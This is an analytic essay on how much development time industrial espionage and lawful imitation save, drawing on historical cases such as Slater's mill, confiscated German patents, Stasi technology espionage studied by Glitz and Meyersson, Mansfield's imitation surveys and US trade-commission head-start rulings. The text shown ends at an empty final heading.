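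On 2 December Slater wrote to Brown that he had had "an oversight" of Arkwright's works (quoted in Housman, *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*). Brown offered him all the profits, after interest and depreciation, if he could make the machines work. Slater built new ones with a woodworker, an iron manufacturer and a general helper, and the mill was running by December 1790 (Belper Research, *Samuel Slater the Industrialist*). Slater's emigration was a crime under British law, though Brown was simply hiring a worker.

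Brown's mill is an unusually clean comparison, because the same owner paid for the equipment that failed and the machines that worked. But it doesn't show how long Brown's mechanics would have needed without Slater. Americans had been building Arkwright machines for only about four years, and one might soon have succeeded. The Barrs' example also shows that bringing over British mechanics was not enough. Slater had experience running this particular kind of machinery.

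France had been recruiting British workers for much of the century. Harris (1998), in *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, describes how it went on bringing over key workers, machines and methods, especially for industries that used coal, despite a British act of 1719 against such transfers. (Parliament passed that act while the Lombes were building their mill.)

Spies often did not understand what they saw, and hired workers often found it hard to repeat abroad what they had done at home because the raw materials and tools were different (ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*). For example, a worker who had learned to run a furnace on one kind of coal had to learn again with another. Cotton spinning may have spread more easily, because local woodworkers and ironworkers could make the machines and the fibre was much the same.

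### German patents after the First World War

German firms received 70 per cent of American patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. During the First World War the United States first allowed its firms to use enemy patents that helped the war effort, and in November 1918 it confiscated all of them. Patents are public, so American chemists could have read these before the war, and the firms mainly gained permission to use them rather than new information. A thief gets unpublished information but no legal right to use it.

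The difference mattered most for ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives. The Haber–Bosch process, which the German firm BASF brought into production in 1913, makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at about 200 atmospheres and 500 °C. It also needs a carefully chosen catalyst to speed up the reaction. BASF's patents described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but left out which catalysts BASF used and how it prepared them, according to *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012).

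During the war the American government spent about $13 million on Nitrate Plant No. 1, near Muscle Shoals in Alabama (*Nitrogen Fixation*). The Allies failed to reproduce the German process before the war ended, and American firms needed nearly a decade. Some of what they lacked was information that BASF could have written down, so a spy with the catalyst recipe might have saved them years of searching. They would still have had to learn how to build and run the high-pressure plant. Although the Allies had not copied the process, France was well on the way to making enough fixed nitrogen for its own explosives by the Armistice, according to *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922), presumably by other methods.

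Owning the factory did not solve the problem either. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired the patents and American production machinery of the German firm Bayer, but could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. In tests for a court case in 1923, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from the German patent. Du Pont had an agreement with a British firm that had bought a confiscated German plant, but Du Pont's first batches of indigo still came out green, and it took several years to succeed.

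Moser and Voena tested whether such difficulties were typical and whether the licences eventually helped. They divided American patents in organic chemistry from 1875 to 1939, nearly 129,000 in all, into 7,248 narrow fields. American firms had licensed at least one confiscated patent in 336 of these fields. The licences covered 727 patents, and the government's licensing body issued most of them between 1919 and 1922. The economists then compared how much American inventors' patenting changed in the two groups of fields:

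effect of licensing = change in licensed fields − change in other fields

This removes anything that affected all of organic chemistry equally, such as better university training or tariffs. In their basic estimate, a licensed field produced 0.151 more American patents a year than it otherwise would have, against an average of 0.619 per field:

0.151 ÷ 0.619 ≈ 24 per cent

Moser and Voena summarise the effect as about 20 per cent. The effect first became statistically significant in patents granted in 1927, which implies applications filed in about 1924. The full effect on applications began in about 1928, six to nine years after most of the licences were granted.

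Firms chose which patents to license, and they tended to pick fields where American chemistry was weak, which makes it less likely that those fields were about to take off anyway. Before the war, American inventors held about half the patents in the licensed fields, compared with 85 per cent across all the fields where confiscated patents were available. French inventors, who were also behind Germany but could not use the American licences, showed no increase in the same fields. These checks make it more likely that the licences caused the rise, but the size of their effect is less certain. Many patents belong to several fields, and when Moser and Voena counted only each patent's main field, the effect of having any licence fell to 8 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, though the number of licences in a field still had a clear effect.

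The figure of six to nine years is better evidence of how long a follower needs to start contributing to a field, once it has the right to use the leader's designs, than of how long it needs to copy a German product. Moser and Voena measured new American inventions, and a firm can make someone else's dye before it invents its own. Some of the delay had nothing to do with skill, since Du Pont cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217 in the recession of 1920. But practice seems to have mattered too. A licence held by Du Pont raised its later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another firm, although Du Pont may have chosen licences that suited research it already had under way.

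The German lead shrank but did not disappear. In the licensed fields, German inventors' share of American patents fell from 67 per cent in 1911 to 2 per cent in 1919, then recovered to 37 per cent by 1930. Confiscation took Germany's existing patents, but German firms kept their laboratories and staff and went on inventing.

### Papers and people from occupied Germany

After the Second World War, the Allies could take both documents and people from Germany. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) compares how the Americans, British and French did this. By the end of June 1946, the American agency responsible had sent investigators on more than 3,400 trips around Germany, seized 55 tons of documents and handled over 29,000 reports. The occupying powers took this material openly as a kind of reparations, and scholars still discuss how that fits international law.

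Many American companies were enthusiastic beforehand but disappointed afterwards. O'Reagan blames much of this on the reports' lack of "know-how", or practical skill. The agencies also collected far more than they could index and distribute efficiently on microfilm, so a useful report might never have reached the engineer who needed it.

Another, simpler reason was that investigators often found German industry less far ahead than they had believed. A complete description of a process saves no time if the process is no better than one's own. In 1919, American chemical firms had been too inexperienced to use German patents quickly. By 1945 their own research was much stronger, but they had less left to learn. This fits the idea that outside knowledge saves the most time for followers that have enough experience to use it but still have much to learn, though one industry in one country is thin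 evidence.

The British first collected patents, blueprints and reports, partly because they could easily copy these for the Americans. When the documents proved hard to turn into working technology, the British put more effort into acquiring know-how, including by hiring Germans. That caused friction with the Americans, because Britain had promised to share what it found and know-how is much harder to share than documents.

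French officials doubted from the start that German science could be moved successfully. They relied more on keeping German laboratories in place, set up joint research centres and placed students alongside German experts. In its introduction to an interview with O'Reagan, the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021) describes the French efforts as fruitful and the American and British reports as relatively ineffective.

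O'Reagan's own dissertation is more cautious. He thinks the French approach may have been better for French industry in the long run, but it gave France less control over German laboratories than officials had hoped. He also warns against taking French researchers' claims about their visits at face value, and says that German staff were of real value to French aeronautics and electronics, but that this value is hard to quantify. The evidence here that people mattered more than papers is therefore mostly what officials and investigators believed, and it includes no measurement of the years saved.

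The Soviet Union at first restarted German rocket and aircraft works where they were, with Soviet specialists working beside the Germans. In October 1946, it forcibly moved ten to fifteen thousand scientific and technical staff east, along with their families, laboratories and entire factories. The planners evidently thought that experts would be less useful without their colleagues and equipment. This went beyond stealing documents or hiring people, and few companies that steal a rival's files could do anything similar.

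## East German industrial espionage: a statistical estimate from the Stasi files

The estimates of time saved in the earlier cases relied on someone's judgement of how one follower would have done without help. East Germany allows a statistical estimate, because its foreign intelligence service logged the technical material it received over two decades, covering nearly every industry. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared this log with the productivity of East and West German industries. A revised edition, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), appeared in the American Economic Review. The main coefficient hardly changed in the revision, but the headline estimate of East Germany's gain more than doubled.

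### The Stasi's technology branch

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran its foreign spying through a branch called the HVA. The HVA's Sector for Science and Technology, which had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, collected Western technology. East Germany relied more on spying as Western governments tightened restrictions on sales of advanced goods to the communist bloc in the 1980s. Most of the informants were engineers and scientists in mid-level jobs at Western companies. One of them, Peter Köhler, worked for Texas Instruments.

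East German enterprises could place orders with the Stasi, much as Soviet design bureaus did in Moscow. Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optical and electronic equipment, had a Stasi office on its premises and received material worth more than 8 million Deutsche Marks between 1977 and 1989. In 2000, Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander compared the firm with its West German namesake and thought it remarkably good at innovation for a company in a planned economy. According to Glitz and Meyersson, spies supplied a significant part of what went into that innovation.

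The historian Kristie Macrakis traced one of these orders through the files. On 27 November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip, for delivery in 1987. The first material did not arrive until 27 May 1988, when a source code-named Zelter supplied information on manufacturing densely packed circuits. A sample memory chip followed on 22 June. Another source, Joker, obtained the technology for the chip itself on 3 September, 21 months after the order. The files describe the order as only partly fulfilled. Each generation of chips is soon outdated, so a delay like this could offset much of the time the stolen material saved.

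Robotron, a computer maker in Dresden, also ordered material on the chip. East German engineers had already taken apart and copied more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, including the IBM 360, which became the model for the Soviet bloc's joint range. By 1973 Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. But case histories like these can't show how much time the spies saved the engineers.

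### From the files to sixteen industries

The Stasi's database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall largely by luck. It lists 189,725 items that 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and a few keywords for each. A small number of informants provided most of the material. The busiest, at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344 items, and half of all informants sent four or fewer.

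Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to one or more of 16 industries. "Microelectronics" counted towards computers and electronics, for example, and "epoxy resin" towards chemicals, plastics and electronics. This let them match 151,627 items, about four-fifths of the total, to at least one industry. Electronics accounted for 100,279 of these, though an item could count towards several industries.

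They then measured each industry's *total factor productivity* (TFP), its output per combined unit of labour and capital. They took output, employment and investment from a later reconstruction of East German statistics, which its compiler, Gerhard Heske, based on confidential internal records and not on the published figures. Neither country's data included the stock of machines and buildings in each industry, so the economists estimated it from past investment. The measure of an industry's gap is

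g = ln(TFP in West Germany ÷ TFP in East Germany)

A gap (g) of zero means equal productivity, and a fall in g of 0.05 means East Germany gained about 5 per cent on West Germany. Productivity levels are hard to compare across two currencies and price systems, but errors in the levels matter less here because the study measures how each gap changed.

### The regression

Suppose the Stasi collected a great deal on chemicals in the late 1970s. The economists wanted to know whether East German chemicals then gained on West German chemicals by more than one would otherwise expect. For each industry j and year t they estimated

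g(j, t+3) − g(j, t) = ρ·S(j, t)/Y(j, t) + η·P(j, t) − θ·g(j, t) + λ(j) + π(t) + ε(j, t)

The left-hand side is the change in the gap over the next three years, since a new technology takes time to affect output.

| Term | What it measures | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| S/Y | Items received in the previous three years, per million euros of East German output | Its coefficient ρ is the effect of espionage, and a negative ρ means that espionage narrowed the gap |
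| P | West German patent applications per million euros of output, minus the East German figure | A rough allowance for each side's own research |
| g | The gap at the start | Industries that are further behind tend to catch up faster anyway |
| λ | A constant for each industry | Removes lasting differences, such as an industry that East Germany always favoured |
| π | A constant for each year | Removes events that affected all industries, such as a recession |
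| ε | Everything else | Must be unrelated to the flow of information, or the estimate of ρ is wrong |

In the 2017 edition, ρ is −0.039 with only the industry and year constants, −0.046 with patents added and −0.049 with the starting gap as well. A typical industry received about 1.5 items per million euros of output over three years, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much this varied, was 1.4. An increase of one standard deviation therefore narrowed the gap by

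0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069, or about 7 per cent

The published edition has a coefficient of −0.052, and its figure for one standard deviation, as ITIF reports it, is 7.3 percentage points.

The 240 observations overlap in time and come from only 16 industries, so they hold much less information than 240 independent observations would. The economists therefore used a stricter statistical test designed for small numbers of groups. Under that test, an estimate this strong would turn up only about 1 per cent of the time if espionage had no effect. Leaving out electronics changed the 2017 coefficient only from −0.049 to −0.043, so the result did not depend on that industry.

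The online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's 2020 edition shows that the result is more sensitive to some other choices. The effect shrinks to −0.034 and loses statistical significance when measured over five years. It also disappears when the information flow is measured per worker instead of per euro of output. Neither check refutes the main result, but a strong and simple relationship should have held up better in both.

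### Did the spying cause the gains?

The regression would understate the benefit of espionage if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind. It would overstate the benefit if the Stasi concentrated on industries that the government was about to supply with better staff and equipment, because the estimate would include the effect of that support. The constants for each industry account for industries that were always favoured, but not for one that became a priority in, say, 1977.

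To deal with this, the economists used *instruments*, which are factors that change how much information arrives but have no other connection with productivity.

The first instrument relies on informants who were already active in 1970. When the Stasi's priorities changed, an engineer at a West German chemical firm could not easily move to an electronics firm. The economists held fixed each of these informants' share of the 1970 material and the industries it concerned, then predicted later deliveries to each industry from the total that these informants sent each year. The prediction therefore does not reflect where the Stasi placed newer recruits.

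The other instrument uses informants who stopped reporting. Some retired or changed jobs, and others were in danger of arrest. Glitz and Meyersson considered only those who had sent more than 20 items a year, since the Stasi would hardly have given up such productive sources by choice. They then calculated how much material each industry lost when these informants stopped. The estimate would exaggerate the effect of spying if West German counterintelligence protected the fastest-advancing industries most closely, because those industries would then have lost informants just as they were pulling ahead. Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that this happened.

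| Method | Coefficient, 2017 | Coefficient, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.049 | −0.052 |
| Informants active in 1970 | −0.066 | −0.072 |
| Informants who stopped | −0.121 | −0.120 |

The larger estimates would make sense if the Stasi had concentrated on industries that were falling behind, but they are imprecise. Under the stricter test in the 2020 appendix, estimates this strong would occur about 15 per cent of the time for each instrument even if espionage had no effect.

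The appendix also shows a more serious problem. Both the actual and the predicted deliveries are divided by the same East German output, so they move together whenever output changes, even if the instrument predicts little about the spying itself. Economists use a statistic called F to judge how well an instrument predicts, and usually want it to be above 10. When the economists divided by each industry's 1970 output instead, which cannot change afterwards, F fell from about 61 to 1.3 for the informants active in 1970, and from about 50 to 4.6 for the informants who stopped. The instruments therefore add less than the first results suggest. The ordinary regression still shows a significant effect when output is fixed at its 1970 level.

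As a placebo test, the economists checked whether the Stasi's deliveries also "explain" productivity in 18 other developed countries that never received them. If spies sent more material whenever West German firms were inventing more, West Germany should also have pulled ahead of France or Japan in the same industries. The test used output per worker because the economists had no comparable TFP figures. The coefficient for all 18 countries together was −0.015, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany in the same test. Only Luxembourg came close to a significant result, and in the opposite direction. With 18 countries, it would be normal for one or two such results to occur by chance.

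This makes it unlikely that the main result comes from something happening in West Germany. In a separate regression in the 2017 edition, the deliveries were also associated with faster growth in East German TFP and had almost no connection with West German TFP, as one would expect if East Germany was using the material. But the placebo test cannot rule out an East German explanation. For example, planners might have given an industry more spies and better equipment at the same time, which would not show up in France's productivity.

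### Which thefts mattered

From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many items from one ("very valuable") to five. The 2.8 per cent of graded items that got the top grade account for most of the effect in the 2017 edition. Each one narrowed the gap about 70 times as much as an average item in the main regression. Items of average value, which made up two-thirds of those graded, had no measurable effect. The files record both arrival and grading dates for 1988 and 1989, when evaluators typically graded an item about four months after it arrived. That was too early to see its effect on productivity, so the grades are unlikely to reflect hindsight.

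However, low-value items seemed to help more than "valuable" ones, and items that the evaluators explicitly left ungraded seemed to widen the gap. These odd results are a reason to doubt the exact factor of 70. The broader finding that a few documents provided most of the benefit is more believable, and it agrees with the Soviet records, which show that projects used only a fifth of the documents they received.

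Espionage also appeared to work best in industries that were already close to the West German level. Glitz and Meyersson divided the observations into four groups by the size of the starting gap:

| Starting gap | Effect of one item per million euros of output (2017) |
|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.388 |
| Second smallest | −0.128 |
| Second largest | −0.065 |
| Largest | −0.032 (not significant) |

They attribute this to absorptive capacity, since engineers who are nearly level can make better use of what they receive. That is plausible, but the averages in the 2020 appendix suggest that the industries closest to the West German level were mainly food, oil refining, mining and utilities. The Stasi sent these industries only about 0.2 items per million euros, so the total effect was about 0.388 × 0.2 = 0.08, close to the average for all industries (0.049 × 1.5 = 0.07). The first few items an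 industry received may have been worth more than later ones, however close the industry was to the West German level. Electronics started far behind and received over five items per million euros, so its effect per item would be small under either explanation. The result is therefore weak evidence that a high-technology follower gains most from theft when it is nearly level with the leader.

East German industries that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents of their own. In the 2017 edition, an increase of one standard deviation in deliveries reduced applications by about 0.16 per million euros of output over the next three years, roughly half the average. The published estimate is slightly larger. Some of the decline may reflect a reluctance to patent anything based on a stolen design, because a patent makes the design public. But the decline also fits Macrakis's account,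 in which spying displaced East Germany's own research.

### East Germany without the spies

To estimate the total benefit, the economists set the flow of information to zero from 1970 and worked forward in three-year steps to 1989. They did this once with East German patenting unchanged and once assuming that enterprises without stolen material would have done more research of their own.

According to the 2017 edition, West German TFP was 189 per cent higher than East German TFP in 1989, or 2.89 times as high. Without espionage, and with the extra research, it would have been about 3.07 times as high. That is a 6.3 per cent increase in the ratio, which the paper wrongly describes as a gap "6.3 percentage points larger". The gap would have grown by about 18 percentage points, from 189 to 207 per cent.

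The difference was much larger in electronics. The 2017 edition estimates that the gap was 416 per cent in 1989, and that it would have been 562 per cent without espionage, or 603 per cent if there had also been no extra research. Espionage therefore slowed the industry's relative decline, but the gap still grew from 376 per cent in 1972, even though electronics accounted for two-thirds of the Stasi's matched material.

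The estimated effect of espionage rose in later versions of Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. The abstract of a version issued in Barcelona says that the average productivity gap between West and East Germany would have been 9.5 per cent larger without espionage. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes the Barcelona version as finding that East German productivity would have been 10.3 per cent lower (ITIF 2020). The published article says that the East-to-West productivity ratio would have been 13.3 per cent lower. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes this last result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would have been without espionage, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15.

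A rough calculation suggests why the estimate more than doubled when the main coefficient barely moved. In the published version of the regression, new material narrows the gap every three years, but a smaller gap also slows the catching up that would have happened anyway. That cancels about 56 per cent of any existing gain every three years. The two effects balance at

0.052 × 1.52 ÷ 0.564 = 0.14

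which is close to the published result. The 2017 simulation used a smaller coefficient of 0.027, from a regression on East German growth alone, and its headline also assumed more home-grown research. On the same calculation, that coefficient gives about 0.08 before the extra research. So the rise in the headline probably comes mostly from a different way of simulating an East Germany without spies, and not from stronger evidence that spying worked.

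The same arithmetic implies that if the Stasi had stopped spying in 1980, more than half of the advantage would have gone by 1983, because East German industry would have made some of the same gains without the spies. With a steady flow of material, most of the gain would have come within about six years, and further spying would only have maintained it. Errors in measuring productivity can make gains look more short-lived than they are, so the advantage probably faded more slowly than these figures suggest. Still, the pattern resembles that of the invented follower that steals continually and stays a fixed distance behind the leader.

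### Converting productivity into years

Neither edition expresses the gain in years, but the published figure allows a simple conversion. An East-to-West ratio 13.3 per cent lower corresponds to

−ln(1 − 0.133) = 0.143

If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, this is equivalent to about seven years of growth (0.143 ÷ 0.02). The result depends heavily on the growth rate, and East German TFP grew more slowly than that in the 2017 data, by an average of 4.6 per cent every three years, or about 1.5 per cent a year.

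| Edition | Gain in log points | Years at 2% growth | Years at 1.5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2017 | 0.061 | 3 | 4 |
| Barcelona abstract, in Glitz and Meyersson | 0.091 | 5 | 6 |
| Barcelona paper, in ITIF | 0.109 | 5 | 7 |
| American Economic Review, 2020 | 0.143 | 7 | 10 |

The seven years mean that without spies, and with growth of 2 per cent a year, East Germany would have reached its actual 1989 productivity in about 1996. Catching up with West Germany would have taken much longer. On the 2017 figures, East German TFP in 1989 was only about 35 per cent of the West German level. At 2 per cent a year, it would have taken 53 years to close the gap, even if West German TFP had not grown.

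The seven-year figure is an average across industries from food to computers, and it reflects 20 years of continuous spying. It doesn't mean that a typical project finished seven years early, since a single stolen design might have saved much more time or none. It also can't be compared directly with the years saved on the Soviet bomb, which refer to one product.

### Macrakis's verdict and the economists'

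Macrakis, who knew the Stasi's files as well as anyone, concluded that its scientific and technical espionage ultimately failed. She argued that the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs, and that East Germany's own innovation suffered as more money went into stealing. Glitz and Meyersson accept that spying reduced East German research, but write that the programme "can by all means be viewed as a success" once all the material is counted.

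Macrakis and the economists used different standards. She asked whether espionage had made East Germany good at high technology, and the widening gap in electronics supports her conclusion that it had not. The economists asked whether industry was more productive than it would have been without spies, and it probably was. Their estimate accounts for lost research as far as patents capture it, but it stops in 1989 and so leaves out any later harm.

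They also base part of their argument on cost. The HVA's last chief put its operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million Deutsche Marks a year. The 2017 edition estimates the benefit in 1988 at 4.6 billion euros, and the American Economic Association gives roughly 10 billion a year for the published edition. ITIF reports a return of more than 500 to 1. However, these costs cover only the spying. Enterprises also had to pay for the engineers, machines and buildings they needed to use the material.

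The size of the estimated benefit is a reason for caution. According to the former head of the Stasi's technology branch, the Stasi's own estimate was just over 1.5 billion East German marks a year at the end of the 1980s. The economists' 2017 figure is equivalent to 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks, which is nearly five times as much if the two currencies are treated as equal and about 20 times as much at the unofficial exchange rate. Intelligence services do not usually understate their achievements, though the Stasi may have missed benefits that spread from one enterprise to another. The regression estimate may also include gains that espionage did not cause.

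The supply of stolen technology ended with the East German state. Glitz and Meyersson think East Germany's investment in spying then lost much of its value, because West German firms had decades of research experience and East German firms had lost their main source of technology. They leave open whether this contributed to East German industry's poor performance after unification. It would be hard to tell, because East German firms also had to adopt the West German currency in July 1990 and compete in an open market.

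## Firm surveys and court rulings on how long independent development takes

East German industry would have made some of its gains without the Stasi, and the same is probably true of most followers that steal. Two kinds of evidence help show how long a follower would have taken without stealing: economists' surveys of companies on how long lawful imitation takes, and tribunals' decisions in trade-secret cases on how long an accused firm would have needed to develop the technology honestly.

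### Imitation without theft

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data on 48 new products from major firms in the north-eastern United States. They chose the firms more or less at random from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. For each product they compared the innovator's development time with an imitator's, measuring both from the start of applied research to the first sale. They considered only legal imitation and included the cost of inventing around any patent in the cost of imitation.

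On average, the imitator needed about 70 per cent of the innovator's time and 65 per cent of its money. But Mansfield later explained in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the products varied widely. Imitation took between 40 and 100 per cent of the innovator's time for only about half of them, and some imitators took longer than the firm they were copying.

For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, even though the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that its patents did not reveal and its rivals could not easily get. Winthrop and Du Pont had faced the same difficulty with German chemicals after the First World War.

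Mansfield and colleagues used the innovators' own estimates for the 14 of the 48 products that nobody had yet copied. Including these products makes the sample more representative than one of successful copies alone, though a firm may overestimate how hard its product is to imitate. A greater limitation is that the firms were established American manufacturers, whose rivals probably had their own laboratories and suppliers. Mansfield reported that companies and countries that spend more on research tend to adopt others' technology sooner. A follower that does little research would probably need more than 70 per cent of the innovator's time.

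Patents often delayed imitators only briefly. Within four years, 60 per cent of the successful patented products had imitators. The firms Mansfield surveyed thought that patents had delayed rivals by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent. Stealing documents would not have removed that delay for a thief who wanted to sell in a country that enforced the patent. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation quicker and cheaper, because the innovator would have had to publish what it was keeping secret. Stealing those secrets would have helped an imitator more than stealing documents about a patented product.

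### How soon rivals find out

Rivals also learn a good deal without spying. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield 1985) used data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and detailed information on how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

An imitator that has learned how a product works must still build prototypes, set up a plant and start production.

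*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, found much slower diffusion using a different measure, the most common delay before one firm cited another's work. This delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A firm usually cites a rival's work only after doing related work of its own, so these figures are closer to the time firms take to use new knowledge than to the time they take to hear of it.

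Information about products probably leaks faster than information about how to make them, since a competitor can buy a product and take it apart. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers in more than a hundred American manufacturing industries how firms protect their innovations. The managers generally thought being first gave better protection than patents, and that secrecy worked better for manufacturing processes than for products. If they were right, a thief has more to gain from a rival's manufacturing processes than from its products.

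### What is left for a thief to save

These surveys suggest a correction to a common way of estimating the time saved, which is to subtract the thief's development time from the leader's. Suppose that a leader took five years to develop a product, and that a rival with stolen plans took two. The theft seems to have saved three years. But at Mansfield's average, a lawful imitator would have needed only 3.5 years:

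T(without theft) = 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 years

time saved = 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 years

Simple subtraction doubles the estimated saving in this example. The range that covered about half of Mansfield's products puts T(without theft) between two and five years, and the saving between zero and three years. The average is therefore useful for correcting estimates across many thefts, but unreliable for any single theft.

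How quickly information leaks also limits how much time theft can save. If a firm steals a description of a product when the product goes on sale, and would have lawfully learned the same information a year later, the theft can bring forward the firm's own version by at most a year. It can save more only if the stolen files include information that doesn't leak, such as process settings or records of failed tests. A spy who immediately reports a rival's decision to develop a product could also shorten the lag by letting a follower start 12 to 18 months earlier.

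### The head-start rule

In trade-secret law, a *head start* is the time a wrongdoer saved by not developing the technology independently. A court can convict a thief without estimating it, but the United States International Trade Commission usually needs an estimate, because it can ban imports of goods made with stolen trade secrets and must decide how long each ban should last. In 1986, in a case about sausage casings, a federal appeals court approved the Commission's approach, under which a ban should last as long as the accused firm would have needed to develop the technology lawfully.

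| Technology and accused firm | Year of order | Length of ban | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage casings, Viscofan | 1984 | 10 years | Time to develop the whole process, including parts that were not secret |
| Cast steel railway wheels, TianRui | 2010 | 10 years | Not stated in the order |
| Rubber resins, Sino Legend | 2014 | 10 years | Not stated in the order, but the judge had recommended ten years |
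| Opaque polymers, Organik Kimya | 2015 | 25 years | Time to develop a comparable commercial product |
| Botulinum toxin, Daewoong | 2020 | 21 months | Evidence from the owner's experts on the manufacturing process alone |
| Electric-car batteries, SK Innovation | 2021 | 10 years | The owner's expert's timeline for developing the whole technology |

The length of a ban is an estimate of T(without theft). It is longer than the time saved because it does not subtract the time the accused firm spent putting the stolen material to use. The Commission also normally counts from the date of its order and gives the firm no credit for the years since the theft, so the date on which a ban ends is not an estimate of when the firm would have caught up honestly.

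### Ten years for electric-car batteries

The U.S. International Trade Commission explained its reasoning most fully in a dispute between two South Korean battery makers, LG Chem and SK Innovation. LG complained in April 2019 that SK had hired its staff and used its trade secrets. SK had already begun deleting documents and continued after receiving the complaint. One list alone named 980 documents, and SK could not find 368 of them. In *Certain Lithium Ion Batteries, Battery Cells, Battery Modules, Battery Packs, Components Thereof* (2021), the Commission ruled against SK by default because of these deletions. The case never reached its scheduled evidentiary hearing.

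The Commission still had to choose a length for the ban, which covered 22 trade secrets. LG asked for ten years, SK argued for one, and the Commission's investigative staff recommended at least five but not ten. According to SK, LG had earlier asked for thirty years and then twenty.

LG's expert, Whitacre, divided the work into five steps:

- building a research team that did not rely on LG's technology
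- resetting SK's process for developing technology
- resetting its manufacturing process
- testing and improving the results repeatedly
- building three series of sample batteries

LG argued that SK could not do any of the steps in parallel because each depended on the one before. Whitacre's timeline was 12.5 years or longer. He said that SK's research department was far too small to develop so much technology at once, whereas LG had nearly 2,000 people working on electric-car battery research in 2017. He thought SK would have needed at least ten years even if it had expanded as fast as it practically could.

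SK's expert, Kohl, estimated that SK could have discovered each secret within a year, with groups of engineers working in parallel. The U.S. International Trade Commission found several faults with this estimate. Kohl had left out seven of the 22 secrets and had not checked whether SK had the engineers, equipment and suppliers he assumed. He had also started from a list of LG's secrets, which told him what to look for, and had treated each secret separately even though they had to work together in one manufacturing process. LG added that if a year was enough, SK could have developed its own technology during the case.

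Much of the gap between the two experts' estimates of one year and 12.5 years comes from how they combined the steps. Kohl treated the tasks as parallel and used roughly the time of the longest one, while Whitacre added the times together. Most real projects do some tasks in parallel and others in sequence, so the staff's position of five to ten years may be closer to the truth. The staff had no commercial interest in the result, though the Commission dismissed their reasoning as conclusory.

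The missing evidence also counted against SK. The U.S. International Trade Commission wrote that the best evidence of how long independent development would have taken "was at the core of what SK is presumed to have destroyed." The presumed destruction is a fair reason to doubt SK's figure, but it doesn't make LG's more accurate.

Even if ten years is right, the theft saved less than that. SK began using LG's secrets in 2017, according to the Commission. If it needed, say, three years to turn them into batteries it could sell, the theft saved seven years. SK could have ended the ban early by showing that it had redeveloped its products without the secrets, but the companies settled, so nobody found out whether SK could have done the work sooner on its own. The Commission cancelled the ban in June 2021 (*Notice of Commission Decision to Institute a Rescission Proceeding*, 2021).

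### Twenty-one months for botulinum toxin

Another South Korean dispute, over the toxin in wrinkle treatments such as Botox, produced a much lower figure. Medytox accused Daewoong of taking its strain of bacteria and its manufacturing process. The judge who heard the case recommended a ten-year ban if both were trade secrets, or at least 21 months if only the process was. In *Certain Botulinum Toxin Products, Processes for Manufacturing or Relating to Same* (2020), the U.S. International Trade Commission found that Medytox had not proved the strain was a trade secret and set the ban at 21 months.

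Both recommendations concerned the same technology and the same accused firm, but a legal ruling about the strain cut the ban from 120 months to 21. In effect, the strain accounted for more than eight of the ten years. A firm can redevelop a process by experiment, but it also needs a strain that produces the toxin well, and not every strain does. However, in September 2020 Daewoong told the U.S. International Trade Commission that it had obtained a strain from another source. If it could have done so years earlier, stealing Medytox's strain would have saved it much less than eight years.

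The 21-month figure came from the complainants' witnesses, so it is unlikely to be too low an estimate for the process, and the Commission's staff accepted it. It also followed a four-day hearing, which the battery case lacked. The parties later settled this dispute as well. The Commission cancelled the ban in May 2021 and withdrew its ruling that October, according to its *Notice of Commission Decision to Vacate Its Final Determination on Remand* (2021). It withdrew the ruling because the settlements had prevented Daewoong from completing its appeal, and it did not say the estimate was wrong.

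### Rubber resins and railway wheels

The rubber resin case shows that the number of secrets need not affect the length of a ban. SI Group, an American company, accused the Chinese firm Sino Legend of using its methods for making tyre resins. Chinese courts had already found no violation, but JD Supra reported that the American judge recommended a ten-year ban. The U.S. International Trade Commission then overturned part of his decision. *Sino Legend Prevails in Business Secret Fight*, an account from China's intellectual property office (CNIPA), says the Commission ruled that most of the claimed secrets did not qualify for protection. The ban the Commission ordered in January 2014, in *Certain Rubber Resins and Processes for Manufacturing Same*, still lasted ten years.

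This could make technical sense if the bottleneck was among the secrets that survived. Ten years may also just have become the usual length.

In the railway wheel case, the ban seems to have lasted its full term. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Limited Exclusion Order* (2010) barred imports of wheels made with the stolen process for ten years from February 2010, and Barber Tianrui Railway Supply, which was subject to the Commission's orders, filed its final compliance report for the period ending on 16 February 2020. That doesn't show that TianRui needed ten years to develop its own process, since it may have found other customers and decided that the American market was not worth the effort.

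### How much weight the rulings deserve

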